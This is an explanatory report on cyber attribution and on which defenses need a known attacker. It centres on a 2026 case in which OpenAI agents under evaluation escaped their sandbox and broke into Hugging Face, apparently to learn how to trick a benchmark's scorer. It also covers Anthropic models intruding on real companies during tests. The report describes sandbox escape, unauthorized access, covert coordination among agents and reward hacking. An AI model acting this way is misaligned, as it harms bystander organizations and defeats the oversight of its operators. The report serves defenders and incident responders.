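# Which defenses against a suspected rogue AI require knowing the culprit

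## Three levels of attribution, and what it means for a response to need one

In computer security, attribution means establishing what carried out an attack, where it came from, and who is responsible for it. This can take weeks or months, and the people defending a network rarely have that long. Suppose a company's monitoring shows an automated intruder moving through its servers on a Saturday night, trying passwords far faster than anyone types. The intruder could be a tool used by a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, or an AI agent (a model connected to software tools so that it can plan and act) that a laboratory lost track of during a test. The company needs to know which defensive steps it may take immediately and which must wait until it has identified the culprit.

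Much of the response to an attack can begin before anyone knows the culprit. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had closed the hole, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the stolen credentials without knowing which model was behind the intrusion. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own. Other responses, such as sanctions, make no sense until someone has identified the culprit.

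A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside what its developer or operator authorized, whether or not it has aims of its own. The word "suspected" is needed because an agent that has strayed from its task can leave the same traces as one that a criminal is steering. These traces, called indicators, include addresses, domains, patterns of behavior, and file hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer, such as a password, token, API key or certificate. The command channel is the route by which an attacker sends instructions to compromised machines and gets results back. A workload is a running job on a computer or in a data center, including a running copy of a model. Defenders can block an address, revoke a credential, cut a command channel or stop a workload. These targets are not people, but they may well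 belong to someone, often a bystander, meaning the innocent owner or user of a machine, account or address that the attack passes through.

### The levels, and the evidence at each

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) splits attribution into three levels by what investigators want to find out. At the technical level, they want to know how the attack worked. The evidence is mostly forensic: indicators, the code the intruder left behind, the commands it issued, and the machines it worked from, which it may own, rent or have hijacked. Technical attribution therefore means establishing what happened and which machines, accounts, code and credentials the attacker used.

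At the operational level, analysts work out the attack's overall design and build a profile of the attacker, whether or not they can name the attacker. They combine the forensic findings with other information, test competing explanations, and link separate events into one campaign. In 2011, for example, intruders broke into the security firm RSA and compromised a login system that it sold to governments and businesses, and a later intrusion at Lockheed Martin reportedly exploited that compromise. An analyst has to connect the two break-ins to see them as a single operation.

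Strategic attribution means establishing who is responsible and why they did it, as a basis for legal or political action. Code seldom reveals a motive, so investigators need other kinds of evidence. In the Moonlight Maze case, in which spies broke into American government networks in the late 1990s, investigators used intercepts and human sources, and reviewed overhead imagery of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow as an inquiry moves from the technical to the political, because each conclusion is further from the forensic evidence and depends more on judgment.

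An invented case shows how much a defender can know at each level. A freight company finds that someone has used a key belonging to its invoicing service to copy files. Within two days, its engineers establish that the intruder came in through a document-upload form, found the key in a configuration file, and took its instructions from comments on a public code repository. They also have the address of a rented server, the hash of a script and a list of the machines the intruder touched. They can fix the form, revoke the key, block the repository and search for the script elsewhere, even though they have no idea who did it.

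A week later, two other freight companies find the same script. All three companies run the same customs software, and in each case the intruder ignored the bank details and went for that software's files. It also worked around the clock. Human crews tend to keep regular hours. Rid and Buchanan report that the command servers used by five Chinese officers, whom the United States indicted in 2014, went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Timing is easy to fake, so the analysts treat it only as supporting evidence. They conclude that one automated operator, probably an AI agent, is looking for flaws in the customs software. This is operational attribution, and it is enough to warn every other firm that runs the software, even though the analysts haven't named the operator.

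A court then orders the company that rents out the server to identify its customer, which turns out to be a small software-testing contractor. The contractor had told an agent to find flaws in a client's test copy of the customs software. The test copy was offline, and the agent went looking for working copies. Everybody now agrees on the facts, but it is still open whether the contractor, the client or the company that trained the model is responsible, and the question can't be settled with more logs.

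### Machine, person, responsible party

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) distinguishes between attributing an attack to a machine, to the person who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. In his example, Tony runs a Defense Department computer in San Francisco, which is attacked from a computer in Arkansas. That computer belongs to Karen, who is 84 and had no part in the attack. George compromised it from Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer.

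Lin argues that the purpose determines which of these levels matters. Tony, watching his files disappear, needs to identify the machine in Arkansas and can ignore for the moment whether Karen is innocent. A prosecutor needs to identify George. A government that wants to deter the next attack needs to know whom George was working for, because that party can always replace him. For Lin, deciding whether that party is the gang, Russia, China or Greece is a matter of policy and political judgment that technical evidence cannot settle.

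Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, find all of Lin's levels in one investigation, the security firm Mandiant's 2013 report on an espionage group it called APT1. Mandiant had the addresses of command servers, a hacker with the alias "ugly gorilla", and, at the highest level, a unit of the Chinese army. Lin notes that Mandiant was confident about the online personas but much less so about the real names behind them. It still reached the army unit, by matching the group's targets, skills and location to the unit's. An investigator can therefore reach a higher level without fully resolving the one below it.

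The two schemes only partly overlap. Rid and Buchanan's operational level produces a campaign profile, which identifies neither a machine nor a person and so fits none of Lin's levels. They give the individual hacker no separate level and treat him as a possible link between the code and an organization. Lin's division is more useful for choosing a response, while theirs better describes what a defender knows a few days into an incident. Lin's middle level is hard to apply when the intruder is an AI, because there may have been no person at the keyboard. He acknowledged in passing that the perpetrator could be a program that someone had set to run on its own, and in the journal version of his essay he describes the perpetrator as only "often a human being".

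In *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace*, the US Air Force lawyer Mejia (2013) divides attribution differently. Actor attribution is about who did it. Act attribution is about how severe the act was, and in particular whether it amounts to an armed attack, the condition under which international law lets a state use force in self-defense. For each combination of severity and confidence about the actor, Mejia gives the strongest response he thinks fitting.

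| | Low confidence about the actor | High confidence about the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Passive defense, such as firewalls and encryption | Diplomatic pressure on a state; investigation and prosecution of anyone else |
| Serious harm | Active defense, up to a counterstrike that only interrupts the attack | A military response, which may include physical force |

Mejia writes that a government needs both kinds of attribution to determine the right response. But the left-hand column of his own grid includes a response even when the harm is grave and the attacker is unknown, though it does not include punishment.

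### What "needing" a culprit can mean

Law enforcement, diplomacy and military action mostly require identifying the offender first, but some other defenses do not. Rid and Buchanan list those three responses and conclude that almost any response to an attack requires identifying the offender. That conclusion is too broad for defense in general, and their own article contains a counterexample. In 2013 the security company Kaspersky published reports on two spying operations, Miniduke and Icefog, without identifying a suspected offender or even a country, and the intruders still retreated.

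A response can require a culprit in three senses. First, it may not work without one. A finance ministry cannot freeze assets without knowing whose they are, and the freight company cannot ask a stray agent's owner to switch it off until it knows who the owner is. Second, a response may work without a culprit but be unlawful. Finlay and Payne point out in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* that a state is legally responsible only for unlawful acts attributable to it, so a government must attribute the act to another state before invoking that state's responsibility. Third, a response may be feasible and legal without a culprit but still be the wrong choice, because the right choice depends on who or what is responsible.

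Two examples pull these apart. Say the server in the freight case stands in a neighboring country, and the government of the victims' country considers knocking it offline. For that to work, the government needs an address and some skill, and the culprit's name adds nothing. The law is another matter. The government might call the strike a countermeasure, which Lin describes as an otherwise forbidden act that a state takes to make another state stop its own illegal conduct. But a server that a private contractor rented, with no state behind it, offers no such justification. (Had the damage reached the level of an armed attack, the position might change: Mejia reads the law as allowing force even against non-state attackers if the country they operate from cannot stop them. So severity affects how much the lawyers need to know.)

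A much milder response would be for the freight company to lock the invoicing account as soon as it spots the intruder. The company owns the account, so the lock works and is legal, but it may still be a mistake. In *Five Reasons Attribution Matters* (2014), the security writer Richard Bejtlich observes that some intruders abandon a system as soon as they notice an administrator, while others spread to new machines or fight for control. Against the second kind, locking one account before finding the rest mainly warns the intruder. Knowing the intruder's habits would help the company decide whether to lock the account immediately. An operational profile would be enough for that, and a name alone would be close to useless.

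A wrong choice does far more harm when a government makes it. For *Infinite Potential*, a report from the research organization RAND, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) had role-players act as the principals of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and recommend a response to the President. RAND calls a response "attribution-agnostic" if it is worth taking whoever the attacker turns out to be. Bejtlich had a similar idea when he called programs to reduce vulnerabilities "attribution free" in some sense, though he thought that dealing with a threat thoroughly required knowing who was behind it.

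### Who "who" is when the intruder is an AI

The question "who did it?" can have five answers when the attacker is an AI agent, compared with a few for a human hacker (for example, the hacker, an employer or a state). An investigator may know only one of the five.

| "Who" can mean | In the freight case | Why that answer may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The running copy | The agent's process on the rented server | Another copy can start elsewhere |
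| The model | The model the agent runs on | Many unrelated customers may use the same one |
| The account holder | The contractor, as the model vendor's customer | Someone may have stolen the credentials |
| The operator | The contractor, who gave the agent its task | It may have intended nothing of the kind |
| The developer | The company that trained the model | It may have had no part in this use |

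Even a single row can have several entries. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face intrusion to "a combination" of its models and, as Fortune (2026) noted, mentioned only two of them.

Different parties also hold the evidence for these answers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this split for agents that run on a vendor-hosted model. The victim sees what the agent did but cannot see the vendor, session or account behind it. The vendor logs each call to the model against an account but cannot see what the agent then did in the world. A victim can therefore complete the technical attribution of its own break-in without getting any closer to identifying the account holder. If the operator runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on its own machines, there is no vendor log to search. The paper excludes that case and assumes that the operator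 holds the account. That assumption fails if the operator uses a stolen API key, just as a stolen password would clear George in Lin's example.

For AI systems that states deploy as weapons, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, separate whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and they insist that a finding on one does not entail a finding on another. Their case in point is NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017. They count the technical question as resolved, against Russia, by an American indictment, while the chain of people who authorized its spread remains undocumented. (They call the deployment question "operational attribution", which is not Rid and Buchanan's sense of the term. Here the term keeps Rid and Buchanan's sense.)

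People usually hold the agent's operator or owner responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agents working alongside people and other agents, found that those around an agent often treat its owner as the responsible party, although the agents did not reliably behave as if they answered to that owner. It raises the possibility that some responsibility lies with the provider whose training made the agent easy to lead astray. In some cases there may be no owner to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the examples of an agent that keeps running after its owner has died and one whose controllers hide behind anonymous shell companies. Strategic attribution might never produce a name in such cases, but the agent would still be running on some machine, using credentials that someone could revoke.

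## The AI intrusions disclosed in July 2026: what was done before the source was known

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI models that the company was testing to measure how well they could attack software. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI intended the test environment to have no internet access, apart from a service called Artifactory that fetched software packages for the agents. The agents found flaws in Artifactory, reached the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face in search of material about the benchmark.

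Hugging Face's disclosure covers the victim's side, and OpenAI's August 26 technical report covers the other. Together they give this sequence (times in UTC).

| Date in 2026 | What the companies knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders trace a scan of its internal network to an ExploitGym run | They advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–7 | An outage leads OpenAI to an administrator-level compromise of Artifactory | It revokes the agents' credentials, rebuilds the service and resumes the tests |
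| July 9–13 | Hugging Face's monitoring picks up signs of an intruder it cannot identify | It cuts the intruder's network access; the last recorded action is at 14:14 on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face knows that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model or whose | It has fixed the flaw, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and told the police; it publishes a disclosure |
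| July 17 | OpenAI knows of the intrusion from the disclosure | It asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | An alert at 12:03 leads OpenAI to an ExploitGym run; it sees no link to Hugging Face | It begins stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | The two companies' evidence matches | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym entirely and cuts the research environment's outbound access |
| July 21 | The public learns that the models were OpenAI's | OpenAI publishes its first account |
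| July 23–25 | OpenAI knows which model did most of the work | It shuts down that model's family, then stops all training and use of the model and its derivatives |

### Containing an unidentified intruder

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, beginning at 02:28 on July 9, according to the timeline quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents first set up a base in a container that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. They got their first secrets out of a Hugging Face production machine early on Saturday, July 11. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands there, they had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They took 7,677 actions on Saturday, more than two-fifths of the total, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the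 intrusion*, which summarizes the same timeline.

It is less clear when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on about July 11. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Both can be true if its monitoring raised alarms over the weekend and its staff connected them on Monday. According to the summary by noze, several tools produced signals during the attack but nobody connected them in time, which fits this explanation. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. There is no sign that not having a suspect delayed its response.

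The repairs required only technical attribution. Hugging Face had to know which part of its data-processing software the intruder had used, which machines the intruder had touched and which secrets it had read. The company could learn this from its own systems and from logs taken from the Modal container while stopping the intrusion. It also began replacing secrets as a precaution, beyond those it knew the agents had reached, and advised users to replace their access tokens. A police report doesn't need a named suspect either. After OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there had been no malicious intent.

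By July 16 Hugging Face also knew a good deal about how the attacker operated. It described an autonomous agent system, apparently built on a tool for security research, that worked through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and ran its command channel over public web services. It did not know which model the system used, but suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without safeguards. Both suggestions were wrong, because a developer had been testing its own models with the safeguards turned down. The mistake seems to have done no harm, since Hugging Face would have had to close the same flaw and replace the same keys in any of these cases. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an attack by an AI agent with no named owner.

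Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports on the site of the training institute SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Its staff had found scattered benchmark code that they could not tell apart from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. If they had known the code came from a test, they might have rebuilt less. But an administrator who wrongly assumes this leaves the intruder inside, and Lee recommends rebuilding from clean copies anyway.

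Hugging Face's work was held up because AI providers' filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, not because the attacker was unknown. Its staff first asked commercial AI models to analyze the attack logs, but the filters blocked the requests. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on the company's own machines. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

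### How the two inquiries met

When OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion, it did so as a possible victim. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk by OpenAI's staff, lists this contact under July 16. OpenAI's later report dates it to July 17.

The agents were still running. Hugging Face had removed them from its own network but could not switch them off, and from July 13 to July 19 they attacked OpenAI's internal systems instead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that by the end of that week they had full administrator access to a research cluster. This is the best argument in this case for identifying the source quickly. Hugging Face protected itself by patching and revoking access, but for six days nobody could stop the agents themselves because OpenAI, the only company able to do so,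 had not noticed.

OpenAI's monitoring finally raised an alert at 12:03 on July 19, about unusual calls from accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders connected it to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store and took control of an underlying machine. OpenAI still didn't know that the activity concerned Hugging Face, but it didn't need to know that to stop the runs.

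The connection emerged during routine cleanup. OpenAI's staff had found an account on an outside storage platform, which the company calls Organization 1, where the agents had been storing files. The account belonged to a bystander whose credentials had leaked. The files included credentials for Hugging Face, so on July 20 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the intrusion. It added that its investigation had also turned up the same Organization 1 account and the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's Artifactory machine.

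None of these matches would have settled the question alone. The two credentials showed that the files OpenAI had found contained material stolen in the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI concludes from them only that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident. The shared account is weaker evidence than it looks, because its credentials had been in a public archive where anyone could have found them. The case rested on the matches together and on internal records, which only OpenAI had, tying the activity to agents in its own evaluation. Even with much more time to study its side of the evidence, Hugging Face could not have ruled out a thief who had stolen from both companies.

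### When Hugging Face had the hostname, and what it was worth

Neither company has said when the hostname surfaced. OpenAI mentions it only in its account of July 20, and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) withholds internal hostnames. Part of the week after July 13 was a delay in reading the evidence if Hugging Face already had the hostname that day, but not if it surfaced only on July 20.

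Hugging Face probably had the hostname in its files when it told the public that the model was unknown. It took the agents' logs from the Modal container while it was still fighting the intrusion, so it had at least some of them by about July 13. By July 16 it had analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events, nearly as many as the 17,600 in the final reconstruction. It may not have noticed the hostname, however. The agents had scrambled much of their traffic, and according to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered from them.

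If an analyst had spotted the name on July 13, they would have learned that an OpenAI machine was involved, but not how. A machine can appear in an intruder's logs because the intruder works from it, passes through it, or has attacked it. OpenAI's Artifactory fitted all three descriptions to some degree, because the agents had broken into it and were sending their requests out through it. To an outsider, that would have looked much the same as a criminal who had hacked OpenAI and was using its server for cover. The Modal customer and the owner of the Organization 1 account were also in the evidence, and both were innocent, like Karen in Lin's example. A name in an agent's log may also not refer to anything the agent used, because an autonomous attacker partly makes up the evidence it leaves behind, as Lee warns in his SANS article.

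A hostname would have been weak grounds for an accusation but a good reason to call OpenAI, and a call could have mattered. When the two companies were in contact on July 17, the other company probably had the hostname and OpenAI was still running the agents. They didn't share what they knew until three days later, after a separate alert.

### What the name made possible

Once OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, it could take steps that Hugging Face could not. By July 23 it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the intrusion and locked away their weights, the numerical parameters a model needs to run. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model. On July 29 it found and shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

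Identifying the source also changed the politics. Schneier thinks the intrusion would have caused an international crisis if the agents had run on a Chinese company's model. From July 16 to July 20, nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out a Chinese model, so a government that reacted to the intrusion then would have been guessing at its source.

A good account of why the agents had attacked took another five weeks. Hugging Face had inferred that they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days they spent at OpenAI's offices, working for the independent evaluator METR. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the investigators found that the agents already had a way of producing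 the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. The investigators also found that 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. These findings are valuable to anyone training the next model, but Hugging Face had cleaned up without them.

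### OpenAI knew the source in June

Knowing the source doesn't guarantee a response. On June 27, twelve days before the intrusion began, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged something scanning the internal network for machines with open points of entry. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. An outside victim might have needed months to learn this. The responders knew which workload was responsible and that their own employer had developed and was operating it. The on-call staff still advised that it was not necessary to stop the run.

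OpenAI has not explained that advice. One possible reason is that when an agent scans a network during a hacking test, the scanning looks like part of its assigned work. If so, knowing the source made the activity seem less alarming. The same staff would presumably have blocked the traffic if it had come from a stranger.

They reacted much more firmly a week later. The agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage late on July 4, and on July 5 responders found an unauthorized administrator account and scripts that let the agents run commands. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. On July 6 they reported it to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. A competent team would take these steps against any intruder. Tests resumed on July 7, and by 12:06 a.m. on July 8 an agent had reached the open internet again by another route.

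The repair fixed one flaw but left many persistent agents in place with an impossible task and every opportunity to look for another flaw. According to OpenAI, an internal team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, and had also noticed instances of forbidden internet access, but the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not understand the message board's significance. They knew who the culprit was but not how it operated, almost the reverse of Hugging Face's position ten days later.

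OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also estimates that its present system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate already knowing what to look for, so it is probably somewhat optimistic. The change in procedure may matter more. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. If the June 27 alert had counted as severe enough, a rule like that would have required anyone who wanted the run to continue to show that the alert was false.

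### Three intrusions that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet. The company began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, when it found the first suspicious transcripts. By the next day, it had found six runs in which a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organization. Three organizations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

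Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection live, so the models didn't need to escape from anything. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company's systems, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, it recognized that the company was real but continued. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

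Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. That distinction matters to a developer deciding what to fix, but it is of little use to a company whose database a model has just accessed.

Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had detected anything. Defenders at Hugging Face, by contrast, had found the intrusion but did not know who was responsible. In this case, the information identifying the source was in Anthropic's transcripts from the start, but Anthropic had not reviewed them closely enough. Revoking a credential or closing a security hole depends little on identifying the attacker, but the victims could not have taken those steps in response to an attack they hadn't noticed.

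In the remaining case, automated defenses did respond. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, long before Anthropic told the registry's staff where it had come from. Before the removal, 15 machines had downloaded and run the package. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The model took credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems. Removing the package protected everyone who had not yet installed it, but the stolen credentials would keep working until the security company discovered the theft and revoked them.

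## Blocking, isolating and patching

Patching requires less knowledge of the attacker than almost any other response. A patch removes a flaw from software, so defenders need to know what the flaw is but not who used it. Isolating a machine, which means cutting it off from the network, requires knowing that the intruder has reached it. Blocking an attacker's traffic or files requires an indicator that identifies them, which the attacker can often change.

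### Patching

After OpenAI's agents escaped through Artifactory, JFrog patched nine previously unknown flaws that the models had found, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*. Any company that runs its own copy of Artifactory can install the fixes. They will work just as well against a criminal who later finds the same flaws.

A patch also works against an attacker that uses new tools and servers in each campaign but always exploits the same flaw. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, explains that indicators from the first campaign may miss the second, but patching every machine stops both. The flaw is often old. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on May 10, 2026. The intruder got in through a flaw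 in marimo, a programming notebook, and Clark concludes from the intruder's commands that an AI agent then took over. When he published his report 16 days later, a fixed version of marimo was available and the US government's deadline for federal agencies to deal with the flaw had passed.

Patching doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, and a capable agent may find another flaw, as OpenAI's agents did within days of the July 5 repair. If defenders know which machine the intruder came through but not how, the cybersecurity agencies of five countries recommend telling the vendor so that it can start work on a fix. Their joint advice, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), also recommends patching known flaws in internet-facing machines immediately and checking for an existing intruder at the same time.

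### Which indicators are worth blocking

In 2013, a Mandiant report linked the hacking group APT1 to a Chinese army unit. The security analyst David Bianco was more excited by the report's technical appendices than by the attribution, but in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) he complained that almost nobody was using them well. Defenders were discussing the long list of domain names and neglecting the data on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. His pyramid ranks indicators like these by how much trouble attackers face when defenders detect them and respond quickly.

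| Indicator, from the bottom of the pyramid up | What the attacker must do after defenders block it |
|---|---|
| File hash | Change a single bit of the file |
| Address | Switch to another, or use an anonymizing service |
| Domain name | Register and host a new one, which may take a day or two to work everywhere |
| Distinctive traces on the network or a machine | Work out what gave the tool away, then reconfigure it |
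| Tool | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Behavior | Learn a new way of working |

Paine and colleagues point out that the indicators an attacker can change most easily tend to be the most precise. A hash identifies one file and produces practically no false alarms, whereas a pattern of behavior may also match legitimate software. They still consider the easily changed indicators useful, because an attacker that could change its hash or address may not bother. Shared indicators were effective even against APT33, which the security industry considers state-sponsored. If several unrelated attackers use the same malicious program, one hash blocks it no matter which of them is using it.

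### When new tools cost almost nothing

Bianco's ranking depends on how much work the attacker must do, and an AI agent makes much of that work easy. In the Sysdig case, the intruder sent 12 requests to the victim's cloud account through 11 different addresses in 22 seconds. A rule that counts suspicious requests by address would have counted only one or two from each. At Hugging Face, the agents' command channel used more than 100 single-use endpoints, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*. OpenAI reports that some of the commands also passed through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. Hugging Face could remove the dataset but could not practically block its own domain.

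The upper levels of the pyramid get weaker too. Clark argues that prewritten attack scripts leave the same traces everywhere, down to the order of the commands and the typing errors, while an agent composes its commands for each target. Defenders can still look for what the attacker is trying to achieve, such as reading credentials, copying a database or becoming an administrator. An agent can search for passwords in many ways, but if it needs one, it still has to obtain it. The security company Elastic draws a similar conclusion from the Hugging Face intrusion and recommends alerts for when a data-processing program starts a command shell or a downloader, when something collects credentials, when someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, and when a new or AI-related program contacts an unfamiliar destination.

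Both companies sell detection products, and Clark is generalizing from one intrusion. Still, their argument follows from Bianco's. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), which is about detection that is hard to evade, also starts from Bianco's ranking. The difference with an AI attacker is that indicators higher up the pyramid also become easy to change. Even so, the intruder Sysdig described made its first two connections from a single address in Indonesia, which any other marimo user could have blocked once Sysdig published it.

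A rule that looks for outcomes and is broad enough to catch a rogue agent will sometimes catch an authorized one, because a company's own coding assistant also reads configuration files and contacts unfamiliar servers. Elastic advises keeping the four alerts on even for approved agents. It also lists signs that an intruder is an AI, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded or following a skilled exploit with a malformed command. These signs are meant to help analysts interpret other alerts, and Elastic recommends against blocking activity based on them alone.

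Defenders who let a server contact only the destinations it needs don't have to identify the attacker or keep up with its indicators. OpenAI went further on July 20 and initially denied its research workloads all outbound access. Such a policy is weakest at its exceptions, and Artifactory had been one of them.

### Grouping events into a campaign

Operational attribution makes blocking and removal more thorough, even if defenders can't name the culprit. Paine and colleagues describe its simplest form, in which analysts notice that several malicious files with different hashes all contact the same server. In a harder form, analysts group intrusions over months by their similar methods. Defenders can then search their old logs for an indicator from one event and may find break-ins they missed.

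Responders also need to group actions within a single large intrusion. Hugging Face sorted the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered into about 6,280 clusters, according to the timeline Schneier quotes. It also used AI to separate the actions that did real damage from decoys. Without this kind of grouping, its responders would have been reading a list of commands, most of which led nowhere.

Grouping also exposes gaps in what defenders know. In his follow-up post, *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013), Bianco suggests sorting everything known about a threat by the stage of the attack. If the resulting dossier shows how the intruder gets in and sends data out, but not how it moves between machines, the defenders know what to look for next. Bianco allows the threat to be a named group or just a category, such as malware that steals banking passwords.

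A profile is most useful for deciding whether the intruder has gone. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed its July 5 repair had solved the problem. It had cleared the agents' message board, but two days later they rebuilt it using a completely different mechanism. If the responders had understood that the agents were cooperating, they could have asked whether any were still exchanging messages by any route. When OpenAI cleaned up again on July 20, its staff had to disable 311 software repositories that the agents were using for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts.

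Knowing which model was responsible would not have been enough either, because shutting it down would have left behind key material and code that another model could use. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found this material, which the earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used it to make themselves administrators. They could produce new administrator credentials whenever they wanted, so they did not need to keep a hidden program on the machine, and a search for one might well have found nothing.

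### Whether to remove the intruder at once

The standard argument for waiting is that acting too early loses both evidence and surprise. In their 2020 advice, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners tell responders to collect logs and other evidence first, then choose measures that don't alert the intruder. Cleaning a machine too soon can erase its memory, which may hold the only record of what the intruder did. Blocking the command channel too soon may achieve little, because the intruder can easily set up another that the defenders cannot see. An intruder who realizes they have been detected may hide, or do as much damage as possible before leaving, for example by setting off ransomware. The agencies use the term "whack-a-mole" for blocking one address after another without finding out how the intruder got in.

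The Hugging Face intrusion supports part of this. The agents had self-restarting footholds on 11 machines, and Hatagale explains that removing them one at a time would not have worked. The defenders had to know about all of them and deal with them together.

But the advice only works if the defenders have time to watch. In the Sysdig case, the intruder made its last recorded database query 69 minutes after first connecting, and copied the database in the final two minutes. No human team could have mapped its reach in that time. The advice is also six years old, and CISA (2020), the American agency among the five, has moved its notice about the advice to an archive of material that may not reflect current policy.

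Waiting also doesn't help unless somebody uses the time. OpenAI's delays in June and on July 19 gave its agents more access and did little to help the responders.

It is also unclear how much surprise helps against an agent. Human attackers may change their plans when they realize someone is watching. In Clark's account, an agent that meets an obstacle tries something else, whether the obstacle is a defender or a missing file. A person supervising the agent might still react as the agencies fear, and defenders who don't know what they are facing can't rule that out.

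Defenders should usually isolate machines quickly and evict the intruder carefully. If data is leaving a machine, they should copy its memory and logs if they can do so in minutes, and then disconnect it. The owner of a wrongly isolated machine can reconnect it after some downtime, but can't undo a data theft. Defenders can then map the intruder's reach from the copies and the machines still running, and remove every foothold they find in one operation. If they need to keep the intruder unaware, for example to gather intelligence, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners suggest containing the affected accounts or devices by reducing their privileges.

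### The cost of blocking shared addresses

Blocking an internet address can harm people who have nothing to do with the attack, because many internet providers put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind a single public address. Providers do this, which is called carrier-grade address translation, because the older address system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. The customers don't choose it and generally don't know about it.

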